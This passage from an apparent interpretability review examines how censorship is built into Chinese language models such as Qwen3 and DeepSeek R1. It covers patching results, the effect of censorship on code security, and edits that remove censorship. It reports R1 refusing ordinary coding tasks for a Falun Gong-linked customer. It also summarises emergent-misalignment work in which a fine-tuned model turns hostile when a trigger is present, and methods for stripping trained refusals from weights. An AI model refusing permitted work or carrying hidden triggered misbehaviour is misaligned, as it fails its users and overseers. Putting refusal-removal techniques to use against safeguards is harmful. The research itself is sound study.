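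GLM-4-9B answers most of these questions accurately, yet Frank found a KL divergence of up to 2.8 between its responses to matched sensitive and control prompts. A model can therefore respond very differently to the two prompts in a pair while censoring little. Repeating the patching on GLM-4-9B would show how much of the effect in Qwen3-8B comes from the subject alone. This objection applies less to the knockout result, because the knockout measures contributions to refusal words and uses only the first meaningful word of the control's answer for comparison.

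Frank did not test whether removing head 17 in layer 17 changes any of Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers. The head may influence refusals, but there is no evidence yet that removing it would noticeably weaken the censorship.

### The MLP blocks in the same model

MLP blocks, as well as heads, contribute to refusals in Qwen3-8B. They accounted for about 23 percent of the direct attribution on the 120 varied prompts and about 61 percent on prompts concentrated on a single subject. Frank suggests that the MLP blocks carry subject-specific signals alongside the heads.

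A further test patched MLP blocks and measured the change along the direction that separates sensitive from control prompts. The most influential blocks had effects between 5.2 and 8.7, compared with about 2 for the attention head suspected of being the trigger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and the trigger is one of 32 heads in its layer. All 32 heads together might have matched a block. Still, the result makes it hard to describe the mechanism as a chain of attention heads. Frank has not divided the MLP contribution into smaller parts, so it is unclear whether a few neurons in each block account for most of its effect.

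### Where did post-training write the behaviour?

Even a head that triggers refusals might have changed little in post-training, because it could be passing on a signal that other components learned to produce. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by swapping weights instead of activations. The method copies one component's weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model, then reruns the base model on the same prompt. If the base model's internal state moves towards the fine-tuned model's, the copied weights are a likely source of the new behaviour.

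Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following. The likely sources of the behaviour were mostly in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered signals from these sources and passed them to later components, which turned the result into text. Activation patching would tend to highlight the middle heads because so much information passes through them, even though the weights that created the behaviour were elsewhere.

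Head 17 in layer 17 could occupy a similar position. It is in the middle of the network, just after the layers where the political signal appears. Frank's interventions all changed activations, so they don't show whether the head's own weights learned anything about politics. Qwen3-8B has a public base model, so a researcher could copy the head's weights into it and test whether the refusal signal becomes stronger. If nothing changed, editing the head might still interrupt the censorship, but it would leave in place the weights that post-training changed to produce it.

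### Changing the heads and reading the answers

Frank ran the same four-part analysis on two American models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each model, one head in layer 13 had the strongest combined result. Its necessity and sufficiency were 3.4 and 3.3 percent in Phi, and 8.4 and 1.3 percent in Gemma. Knocking out the head weakened three of five later heads in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

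Frank also tested whether changing the heads in these two models affects what they write. In an initial test, Phi refused all 30 prompts both before any intervention and after Frank removed its suspected trigger. Changing a group of heads in the same layer left 28 refusals, and changing 26 heads across several layers left 18. The equivalent test in Gemma had almost no effect. The model still refused 29 of 30 prompts after Frank intervened on all the selected groups of heads. An automated rule counted the refusals in both tests.

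A larger experiment on Phi used human readers, who did not know which heads had been changed in each case. Its prompts were harmful requests, not political questions.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The suspected trigger alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
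| 26 heads across several layers | 14 of 33 |

No single layer was essential, but changing ten heads in different layers ended three quarters of the refusals. Redundancy would produce this result, because if heads in several layers can each sustain a refusal, changing those in one layer leaves the others intact. Changing the group of 26 heads had a smaller effect than changing the group of ten, perhaps because the larger group included heads that work against refusal. The difference was six answers, so it could also be chance.

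The readers judged only whether each answer was a refusal, so a garbled answer would count as a success. The experiment also didn't change ten randomly chosen heads for comparison, so some of the drop in refusals could come from general damage to the model. The result shows that a refusal can depend on a group of heads without depending visibly on any one of them, but it concerns safety refusals in an American model, and political refusals in Qwen may not work the same way.

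These results differ from the internal measurements. In Gemma, the suspected trigger had higher necessity than in the other two models, and knocking it out weakened later heads, yet changing whole groups of heads barely affected the answers. A change in internal scores affects the answer only if it is large enough to change which word the model picks. If "Sorry" scores far above every alternative, reducing its lead by a tenth does not change the refusal.

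### Is the mechanism more spread out in larger models?

Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The table shows the largest reduction in ℓ after the sensitive prompt from intervening on any one head.

| Family | Smaller model | Largest effect | Larger model | Largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 1.015 | 9B | 0.129 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.137 | 32B | 0.105 |
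| Phi-4 | 3.8B | 1.422 | 14B | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.906 | 72B | 0.016 |

In all four pairs, the effect was smaller in the larger model, by a factor ranging from 1.3 in Qwen3 to about 57 in Qwen2.5. Some decline is expected, because a larger model can spread the same computation over more heads. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend, especially when the effect changed so little in Qwen3.

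Patching gave less consistent results. In three of the families, the best candidate's necessity was lower in the larger model, but in Qwen3 it rose from 1.1 to 3.2 percent. The candidates' location also changed with model size. The suspected trigger in Qwen3-8B is about halfway up the network, while the best candidate in Qwen3-32B is 88 percent of the way up. An engineer who found the right head in a small model would therefore have to search again in a larger one from the same family.

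The search can give unstable results. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top candidate changed from a head in layer 13 to one in layer 27 when Frank increased the number of pairs from 16 to 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to heads in layers 77 and 26. Both models are among nine additional ones in which Frank searched for candidates but didn't test whether later heads depend on them, so these results don't confirm that every model has a trigger. If many heads contribute about equally, we would expect the top-ranked one to change with the prompts and the method.

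The results also changed between generations of Qwen. In a small test with 24 pairs, output attribution for the leading head was highest in Qwen3-8B and much lower in the two Qwen3.5 models. As described earlier, the Qwen3.5 models gave official answers instead of refusing. The attribution measures a preference for refusal words, so it would fall whenever a developer replaced refusals with official answers. Identifying the components that produce official answers requires a different measure.

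### Official answers in Qwen3.5-9B

A May 2026 blog study of Qwen3.5-9B examined the model's *verdict*, essentially whether an answer follows the official line. According to the study, three directions in the residual stream form between layers 11 and 20, and MLP blocks write most of them. From layer 20 to layer 31, many components carry redundant copies of the verdict.

The evidence comes from interventions with very different effects.

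| Intervention in Qwen3.5-9B | Verdicts that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| Steering in the early stage | Up to about 100% |
| Replacing the full residual stream | 31% |
| Replacing only the values along the three directions | 7% |
| Setting 600 late neurons to zero | Almost none |

Steering can push activations arbitrarily far along a direction, whereas replacement uses values that the network produces by itself. The near-perfect steering result therefore shows that these directions can be used to control the model's verdict, but not that they normally determine it. Replacing only the values along them flipped 7 percent of the verdicts, less than a quarter of the number flipped by replacing the whole residual stream. Most of the information that determines the verdict seems to lie outside the three directions.

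If a researcher replaces the residual stream at every token position in a layer with the one from another prompt, the later layers receive the same input that prompt would give them and produce its answer. Nearly all the verdicts should therefore flip when the other prompt led to the opposite verdict. The 31 percent flip rate suggests that the replacement covered only some positions and that attention heads in later layers picked up the original verdict from the rest.

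The result for the 600 neurons fits the claim of redundancy, in which other neurons back them up, but it also fits other explanations, such as that these neurons never mattered. They make up less than half a percent of the roughly 147,000 neurons in twelve layers of MLP blocks in this model. In the DPO experiments described earlier, changing the 256 most toxic neurons also had little effect, because small changes in very many other neurons produced most of DPO's effect. Setting progressively larger groups of neurons to zero, with random groups of the same size for comparison, would help distinguish redundancy from irrelevance.

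The early stage is less local than the study claims. Spreading the intervention across layers worked as well as concentrating it where the directions are supposed to form. If a few layers determined the verdict, targeting them should have worked better. A vector added at any layer stays in the residual stream unless later components cancel it, so successful steering at a layer is poor evidence that the layer is important.

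### One mechanism for every subject?

The effect of steering varied widely by topic in the Qwen3.5-9B study. At one fixed strength, 86 percent of the answers about Hong Kong left the official line, but only 9 percent of those about Taiwan did. The official position on Taiwan may be more strongly trained, so that the same steering strength isn't enough to overcome it. The answers about Taiwan may also depend partly on components that the three directions don't reach. Testing several strengths on each topic would help to separate these explanations. If answers about Taiwan began to change at a higher strength and remained coherent, they would probably depend on the same mechanism as those about Hong Kong.

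Frank varied how much of the direction for political sensitivity was subtracted or added in Qwen3-8B, at the layer where the model appears to recognise the subject. Subtracting more of it gradually reduced refusals of the eight Tiananmen questions from 100 percent to zero. Adding it while the model answered the control questions made it refuse some of those too, but the amount needed depended on the subject. At the highest strength, the model refused 75 percent of the controls matched to questions about internal party politics and about Xinjiang, and 50 percent of those matched to questions about the Great Firewall. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong or Falun Gong, but the AI judges labelled its answers as official in tone.

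These figures come from only eight prompts per subject. The judges were fairly reliable at telling refusals from other answers in Qwen, and a human audit found them about 97 percent accurate for most of the output but did not validate the finer labels. With those reservations, the same push led to refusals on some subjects and apparently to official answers on others, so a shared signal for sensitivity may feed into several learned responses. Removing that signal could weaken all of them, as subtracting the direction did for Tiananmen, while removing the components that produce refusals would leave the official answers in place.

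### Heads or MLP blocks?

The studies probably disagree less than they seem to. When a question mentions Taiwan early on, only an attention head can carry that fact, or a conclusion drawn from it, to the position where the answer begins. MLP blocks can then transform what arrives there. A censored answer to such a question needs both steps, and each study may have emphasised the one its measurements could best detect.

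Frank's main patching test included only attention heads, but additional checks found that MLP blocks also had large effects. The Qwen3.5-9B study looked for the components that write three particular directions, and MLP blocks could easily rank above heads on that measure. The models are also from different generations. One study measured mainly refusals and the other measured official answers, and a model might well use different components to produce each.

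Political answers also seem to depend on several kinds of component together in Google's Gemma 3 models, which were developed outside China. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) examined cases where rewording a prompt changed these models' political stance. The patching results suggest that the change may pass through the outputs of middle and late layers at the last position of the prompt. In the larger models, patching only the attention or only the MLP activations mostly moved answers back towards neutrality, without restoring the original stance. Patching a whole layer's output may have had more effect than patching either part alone because that output includes everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

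A fairer comparison would use one model and one measure. A researcher could take questions that Qwen3.5-9B answers with the official account and pair each with a rewording that gets a factual answer. They could then patch all the attention heads in a layer together, followed by the whole MLP block in that layer. Because both prompts in a pair would have the same subject, a head that only carried the word "Taiwan" would carry the same information in both, which would remove the main weakness of the Qwen3-8B experiments. Scoring the complete answers for facts would also show whether the patch had ended the censorship or only changed how the answer begins.

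## Does training a model to censor affect unrelated tasks?

Training a model to censor might also change how it does work unrelated to politics, even if engineers could find every component that produces its censored answers. This possibility is the strongest argument for calling censorship distributed. Post-training on official answers changes weights that the model also uses to write programs, so naming a sensitive place or group in a request might make the program worse. Most of the evidence comes from coding, because researchers can request the same program many times, change only the customer it is for, and check the results for flaws.

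### Refusing ordinary work

The most obvious side effect is that the model refuses unrelated tasks. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs that had nothing to do with religion or politics. When told that the code was for a group run by Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused 45 percent of the time, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the refusals.

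In the refusals that CrowdStrike describes, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, often with pieces of code. Sometimes it also noted that Falun Gong was sensitive and proposed to focus on the technical side. The final answer was a one-sentence apology. R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors its answers to direct questions, but these refusals show that it can also censor after reasoning at length. CrowdStrike calls the behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch", but a sudden refusal doesn't show that a single component causes the behaviour.

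### Did political words make R1's code less secure?

CrowdStrike's main finding concerns the security of the code that R1 did write. The researchers prepared 50 coding tasks, such as handling payments or storing passwords, and began each prompt with a sentence telling the model whom it was working for. They tried 121 versions of this sentence, combining organizations such as a bank or a hospital with phrases such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". They ran each task with each version five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

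When the prompt named no customer, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a national security publication, reports a rate of 16 percent for one of the Western models in the comparison. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is about 43 percent.

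Each version of the sentence received 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With samples this small, a rate of 19 percent typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points by chance. If none of the sentences had an effect, the highest of 120 rates would still be about 6 points above the average. The Tibet result is 8 points above the baseline, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But the largest of many results usually exaggerates the true effect, so a repeat would probably give a smaller increase.

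The comparison also changes two things, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Software that runs machinery may be harder to write securely for any customer. Comparing the Tibet rate with the rate for an industrial control system with no stated location would isolate the political effect.

The scoring is another source of doubt. A human reader checked 85 answers and agreed with the judge on 91 percent of them. That is accurate enough to estimate an overall rate, but the judge could still have made more errors for some customers than for others. If a program's comments or page titles mentioned Uyghurs, the judge's associations with the word might have affected the score.

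CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web application in a prompt with several political references, and R1 built one called "Uyghurs Unchained". The application looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page and read users' data. R1's code had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the request. The flaws were milder when R1 built a website for a football fan club, but that request also differed in ways unrelated to politics.

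### Other Chinese models

For *What's in America's Code?*, the American consultancy Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, it asked the models for an administration program, either without naming a user or for a US government agency. In another, it asked for tools that American agencies might use against China and matching tools aimed at Russia. For example, it asked for software to detect Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, and for software to detect Cozy Bear, a group linked to Russian intelligence. The table combines Booz Allen's figures with the descriptions in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

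| Model | China-related tasks refused | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | Up by 20% or less |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | Up by 130% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | Up by 20% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | Down by 18% |

If training a model to censor made its code less secure, the models that refuse most should show the largest increases in vulnerability. MiniMax refused most often but showed only a small increase, and Kimi refused a third of the tasks and showed no increase. Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. Four Chinese models are too few to rule out a relationship, and refusals measure only one form of censorship, but these results give the hypothesis little support.

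Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the China version of every task, but its own chart shows refusal rates of 8 to 80 percent. Because of refusals, it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. The requests a model accepts may differ from those it refuses, so excluding the refusals could create or hide a difference in code quality.

One of its examples also suggests that the cause doesn't have to be political. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax cited a rule against military assistance in its reasoning, then wrote the program anyway, but the code referred to six software libraries that don't exist. That rule could appear in any company's safety policy. A model that has learned to treat a request as doubtful, for any reason, may write worse code in response.

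Neither company alleges sabotage. Booz Allen says the models did not generate backdoors (deliberate hidden ways into a program), and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code.

### Removing the censorship from Qwen3-Coder

If censorship training causes the insecure code, removing the censorship should make the code safer. Hirundo, an Israeli company that edits the weights of language models, tried this on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly asked the model to build a web service where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. The requests differed only in the customer they named.

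The task came from BaxBench, an open benchmark that runs each application and attacks it. This is a better measure than having a language model judge the code, because it tests whether the attacks work. For each named customer, Hirundo built 190 applications with the original model and 190 with a version from which it had removed what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

A Russian news article, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), reports that 70 percent of the original model's applications for an American defence contractor were exploitable, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese one. Luria gives this gap as 19 percent, the relative difference. Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone's secrets. When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, the American contractor's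 applications were still 27 percent more likely to be exploitable than a neutral customer's. Luria reports that none of these gaps remained after the edit, and that the edited model built working applications as often as the original on ten other coding tasks.

The gap between the two contractors is uncertain. With 190 applications in each group, a difference of 11 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 21 points. Hirundo also had 12 possible gaps to choose from, because four kinds of customer make six pairs and each pair can be compared on two measures (exploitable applications and leaked secrets). Even if the customer made no difference, a researcher who tested all 12 at the usual significance threshold would have a fair chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap.

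The disappearance of the gap is harder still to establish. To show that the edit reduced it, Hirundo would have to compare the gap before with the gap after, and each is uncertain by about 5 points. The uncertainties combine to about 7:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7

A fall from 11 points to zero is therefore only about one and a half times the typical error and can easily happen by chance. Finding a gap in one model and none in the other isn't enough to show that the models differ.

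The measure might also mix security with competence. Hirundo counted an application as exploitable only if it ran and let users log in. If the rates are shares of all 190 applications, a customer who received more working applications would also receive more exploitable ones. Suppose attacks succeed against 78 percent of working applications for both contractors, but 90 percent of the American's applications work and only 76 percent of the Chinese one's do:

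American contractor = 0.90 × 0.78 = 70 percent

Chinese contractor = 0.76 × 0.78 = 59 percent

The model would then have written equally secure code for both and more reliable code for the American. Comparing the rates of insecure code among only the working applications would show whether this happened.

CrowdStrike had already run R1's weights without DeepSeek's software, which weakens Luria's argument that Hirundo was the first to prove that the behaviour is in the weights. Hirundo's new evidence is the edit, which may have removed more than one thing. Any change to the weights could disturb a small effect that depends on a few words in the prompt. Editing a second copy of the model to remove something unrelated, such as a preference for a certain writing style, would show whether the political part of the edit mattered. Hirundo also publishes the edited model and sells the service that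 produced it, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence, especially if it included other kinds of application.

### How political training could affect code

CrowdStrike suggests that R1's insecure code might be a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should rule over humans.

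The effect depended on what the training examples implied about the assistant. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become hostile. Both versions of the examples taught the model to write the same flawed code, but only the other version showed an assistant deceiving its user. The model trained on that version seems to have learned a general tendency towards bad behaviour, which made it more likely to produce the deceptive examples.

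Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for this tendency inside the network by comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. A small number of features accounted for much of the change. The most important feature was normally active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. So training on a narrow set of examples changed behaviour on a wide range of subjects by acting through a few features.

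Censorship training could have a similar effect. Official texts describe Falun Gong as a dangerous cult, and training a model to repeat this might strengthen a general feature for disreputable people or hostile dealings. If a coding request then mentioned Falun Gong, the feature would activate, and components that influence code quality might respond to it.

Only a small part of the political signal would have to reach those components. Treat a vulnerability as a single choice between a secure and an insecure line of code, and measure its probability p in log-odds, the scale on which a network's scores for two alternatives add up:

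log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, the rise in the vulnerability rate from 19 to 27.2 percent is a shift of about 0.5, from −1.45 to −0.98. Raising the probability of a refusal from 1 to 99 percent requires a shift of about 9.2. The effect on R1's code is therefore about a twentieth as large as the effect of a signal that turns an answer into a refusal almost every time. Real programs involve many choices, but the comparison shows how a strong political response could slightly affect other work without anyone intending it.

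The analogy with emergent misalignment has two weaknesses. First, Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and found bad answers elsewhere, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires the opposite, that political training led to insecure code. Second, R1's code is about as secure as a comparable model's until a sensitive name appears, so the training would have to affect code only when such a name is in the prompt. Betley and colleagues did train a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular marker, and it gave hostile answers mainly when the marker was present. A political name might act as such a marker, but it would then probably affect other work too. If so, R1 should give worse medical advice or financial planning to a customer in Tibet, which would be easy to test.

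If the explanation is right, the cause and the mechanism could both be small, but their effects would extend beyond political answers to code. Removing the mechanism would repair both. Strictly, this would fail the selectivity test because it would change something other than the censorship, but few developers would object to safer code.

### Explanations that don't involve censorship

Pretraining alone might lead a model to write worse code for some customers. A base model is more likely to write amateur code if the prompt resembles an amateur's request. If the corpus contains professional software for American banks but little for Tibetan community groups, the model might write worse code for the groups, and some of that difference could survive post-training even if nobody had trained the model on political answers.

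CrowdStrike found that a distilled version of R1, based on Meta's Llama, often had more extreme biases than R1. Yet in some tests, the distilled models censored far less than R1. If a model that censors less writes more biased code, the bias may come from something other than the censorship. It could come from Llama's own pretraining, or irrelevant details might affect a smaller model more.

Researchers could test the pretraining explanation by giving the same prompts to Llama before it was trained on R1's answers. They could also replace Tibet with places that are equally rare in English-language software but not sensitive in China, such as Bhutan. If the code for Bhutanese customers were as insecure as the code for Tibetan ones, political training would be an unlikely cause.

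The wording of a prompt can also change the task. Booz Allen's longer prompts for an American engineer mention specific federal security standards and ask for "hardened" code, while its neutral prompt doesn't mention security. Code written to meet those standards may be more complicated and have more places for errors. Hirundo's comparison is closer because its two contractors differ only in nationality. But "US defense contractor" and "Chinese defense contractor" could still lead a model to write different kinds of software. Paraphrasing both descriptions would show whether the gap depends on the exact words.

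An experiment like the one in which Naseh and colleagues taught a Qwen model to censor the topic of Taiwan could directly test whether censorship training makes a model write worse code. A researcher would train one copy of a model from outside China on censored answers and another on ordinary answers to the same questions, then give both copies CrowdStrike's coding tasks. If only the first copy wrote worse code for Taiwanese customers, the censored answers would be the cause.

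### Does censorship make a model less capable?

Bad answers to political questions don't show that political control makes a model worse at everything. A model that evades a question about Taiwan won't necessarily do worse at geometry. In early 2024, ChinaTalk reported a trade-off between content control and a chatbot's competence at open-ended questions, based on political questions put to four Chinese chatbots. But it also judged that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship.

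Chinese developers have since built strongly censored models that do well on mathematics and coding, even if political training weakens them somewhat. R1 did well on a mathematics competition, and Perplexity's less censored version did no better. When CrowdStrike's coding tasks didn't name a customer, R1's code was nearly as secure as a Western model's.

These scores can't show that censorship training does no harm to performance on unrelated tasks. Developers differ in their data, computing power and methods, and any of these differences could hide a small loss. Chance could also hide one. If two models each answer about 80 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between their scores typically varies by 1.8 percentage points by chance, so a one-point loss couldn't be distinguished from chance.

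Companies that remove censorship provide closer comparisons because the versions with and without it come from the same model. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Hirundo's edit of another Qwen model. Hirundo reported that censored or biased answers to 500 political prompts on 15 topics fell from 89.8 to 2.8 percent, and that general abilities such as reasoning, coding and mathematics were largely unaffected. Luria, who runs the company, told CBS News that "everything in a model is entangled with a lot of other things". If so, standard benchmarks may miss some of what the edit changed.

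Nous Research, an American AI lab, retrained Qwen3.8-27B on about 53 million tokens. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the lab reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 to 1 percent and that the model performed tasks as well as before. Nous concludes that the political content was a thin layer and that removing it left the rest of the model intact.

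Both results come from the companies themselves, and neither company reports that its model became more capable in general without the censorship. This is evidence against a large ongoing impairment, such as a mechanism that interferes with every answer, but censorship could still have permanently reduced the models' abilities. If a developer left useful documents out of pretraining or used part of post-training for political examples, removing the resulting behaviour wouldn't teach the model what it had missed.

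The model may also lose abilities that these benchmarks hardly cover. Mathematics has no official answers that conflict with the correct ones, but a historian might ask a model to weigh conflicting accounts of a famine, and an investor might ask how likely a government is to change its policy. A model trained to favour one account of China's past could handle such evidence badly even when the question concerns another country. Researchers could test for this by asking about famines and policy changes in countries that are not sensitive in China.

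## Can censorship be removed once located, or kept separable by design?

Even after accurately locating the components that produce censored answers, an engineer might not know which weights to change. Early evidence of this came from research on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps to rewrite it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly.

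To locate a fact, they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

tracing effect = (P restored − P noised) / (P original − P noised)

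Next, they made the model give a false answer instead, using ROME, which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix in one MLP block. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

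Part of the reason may be that almost every edit worked. On average, ROME achieved 99 percent of the largest possible change in probability at layer 6, and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. Tracing predicted success somewhat when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

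An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact because it can write a new signal to the residual stream that outweighs what the other layers write. If the same holds for censorship, an engineer might remove it without knowing where it is, and a successful edit wouldn't show that the edited layer had been responsible. The attention head that Frank identified as a possible trigger in Qwen3-8B could be a poor place to edit even if it is a trigger. But habits such as censorship may differ from facts in this way. An engineer could find out by applying the same edit to each layer of a censored model in turn and comparing the results with those of patching.

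### How other components compensate

An edit needs only one strong signal to overwrite an answer, but deleting a component can fail because other components make up for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. The backup heads described earlier are one example. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when individual attention heads were removed. It usually restored only part of the lost effect, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

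A newer explanation is that the compensating components don't switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components oppose the signal all along, and oppose it less when it weakens. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict:

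contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the researchers remove the signal, and −1 when they replace it with the signal from the opposite statement. The constant b is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, because it contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The researchers had chosen components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

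A censored model might work in a similar way. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the lead of "Sorry" over the first word of a normal answer, and a counterweight has b = 1 and γ = −2:

before removing the neuron: 4 + (1 − 2) = 3

after removing the neuron: 0 + (1 − 0) = 1

Removing the neuron lowers the lead by 2 instead of 4, and the model still refuses. The counterweight works against refusal until someone removes the neuron, so a search for components that support refusal would miss it. Deleting only the counterweight would raise the lead from 3 to 4.

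This kind of opposition seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, including Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. Later layers also adjusted their correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. An edit that weakens one layer's contribution may therefore also weaken the correction, and so change less than expected.

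Direct opposition doesn't explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten attention heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small research model. Other heads compensated more as the removals accumulated. But when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads, the backup heads didn't respond in the same way, so their response to a full removal must depend partly on other routes through the network.

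Training can also strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that after a model was fine-tuned on a simple language task, other components compensated more for the removal of one attention head used in that task. If training on censored answers has the same effect, censorship could be hardest to remove by deleting components on the most heavily trained subjects. These experiments concerned other tasks, so the amount of self-repair in political censorship is unknown.

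### What weight edits have achieved

An engineer can make activation steering permanent by building it into the weights. Suppose a matrix W produces the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, and v is a direction of length 1 linked to refusal. The engineer replaces W with

W′ = W − a · v(vᵀW)

With a = 1, the component can no longer write anything along v. To keep the direction out of the residual stream, the engineer has to change every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the initial token vectors. Because this edit changes matrices throughout the network, its success wouldn't show that the censorship had been in one place.

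Deleting a direction may also not be enough. When Frank subtracted the political direction from Qwen3-8B one layer at a time, most refusals persisted at a strength of 2, which already reverses the direction, and ended at a strength of 8. Editing every layer might work at a lower strength because no later layer could write the direction back, but it could also do more damage to the model's representation of the subject.

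The largest reported reduction in censorship from a weight edit comes from the company Interpretic AI, which released a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Interpretic tested both versions in Chinese on the 113 politically sensitive questions in Pan and Xu's set. A language model judged that 98 of the original's answers (86.7 percent) and four of the modified version's (3.5 percent) were censored. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate after the edit is probably between 1 and 9 percent for questions like these.

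Interpretic calls its method a "targeted weight edit" but has published no paper or code, so outsiders can't tell how many weights it changed or whether it also trained the model. It doesn't name the judge or mention any human checks. No independent replication had been found by 1 November. The restriction to Chinese also matters because SpeechMap, a public project that tests what chatbots will discuss, found in 2025 that the earlier Qwen3 models censored most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and sometimes in Finnish. An edit that works in the most censored language may also work in the others, but this would need to be tested.

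Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may be wrong. Inaccuracy remained a large problem after Nous Research retrained the same Qwen model. *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, a Russian news article, reports that Nous tested its version on 803 prompts in seven categories, including free speech, free markets and the environment. The retraining had removed nearly all the propaganda, but the average score for factual accuracy rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

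The original Qwen3.8-27B appears to censor 87 percent of answers in one company's test and 22 percent in the other's. The two tests differ in their questions and in what they count, so the figures can't show whether editing or retraining removes more censorship.

Another company, the Spanish quantum computing firm Multiverse, claims to have removed censorship from DeepSeek's R1 by compressing the model. Futurism's *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square* reports the company's claim that the model shrank by 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. The compression supposedly removes weights that contribute little, along with specific behaviours such as censorship. The compressed model then answered questions about Tiananmen and about Xi Jinping's removal of presidential term limits. Because the compression changed so much of the model, this result is weak evidence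 of how many weights the censorship needed. Compression alone also doesn't reliably end censorship, since compressing R1 1776 made that model start refusing again.

### Why unlearned material comes back

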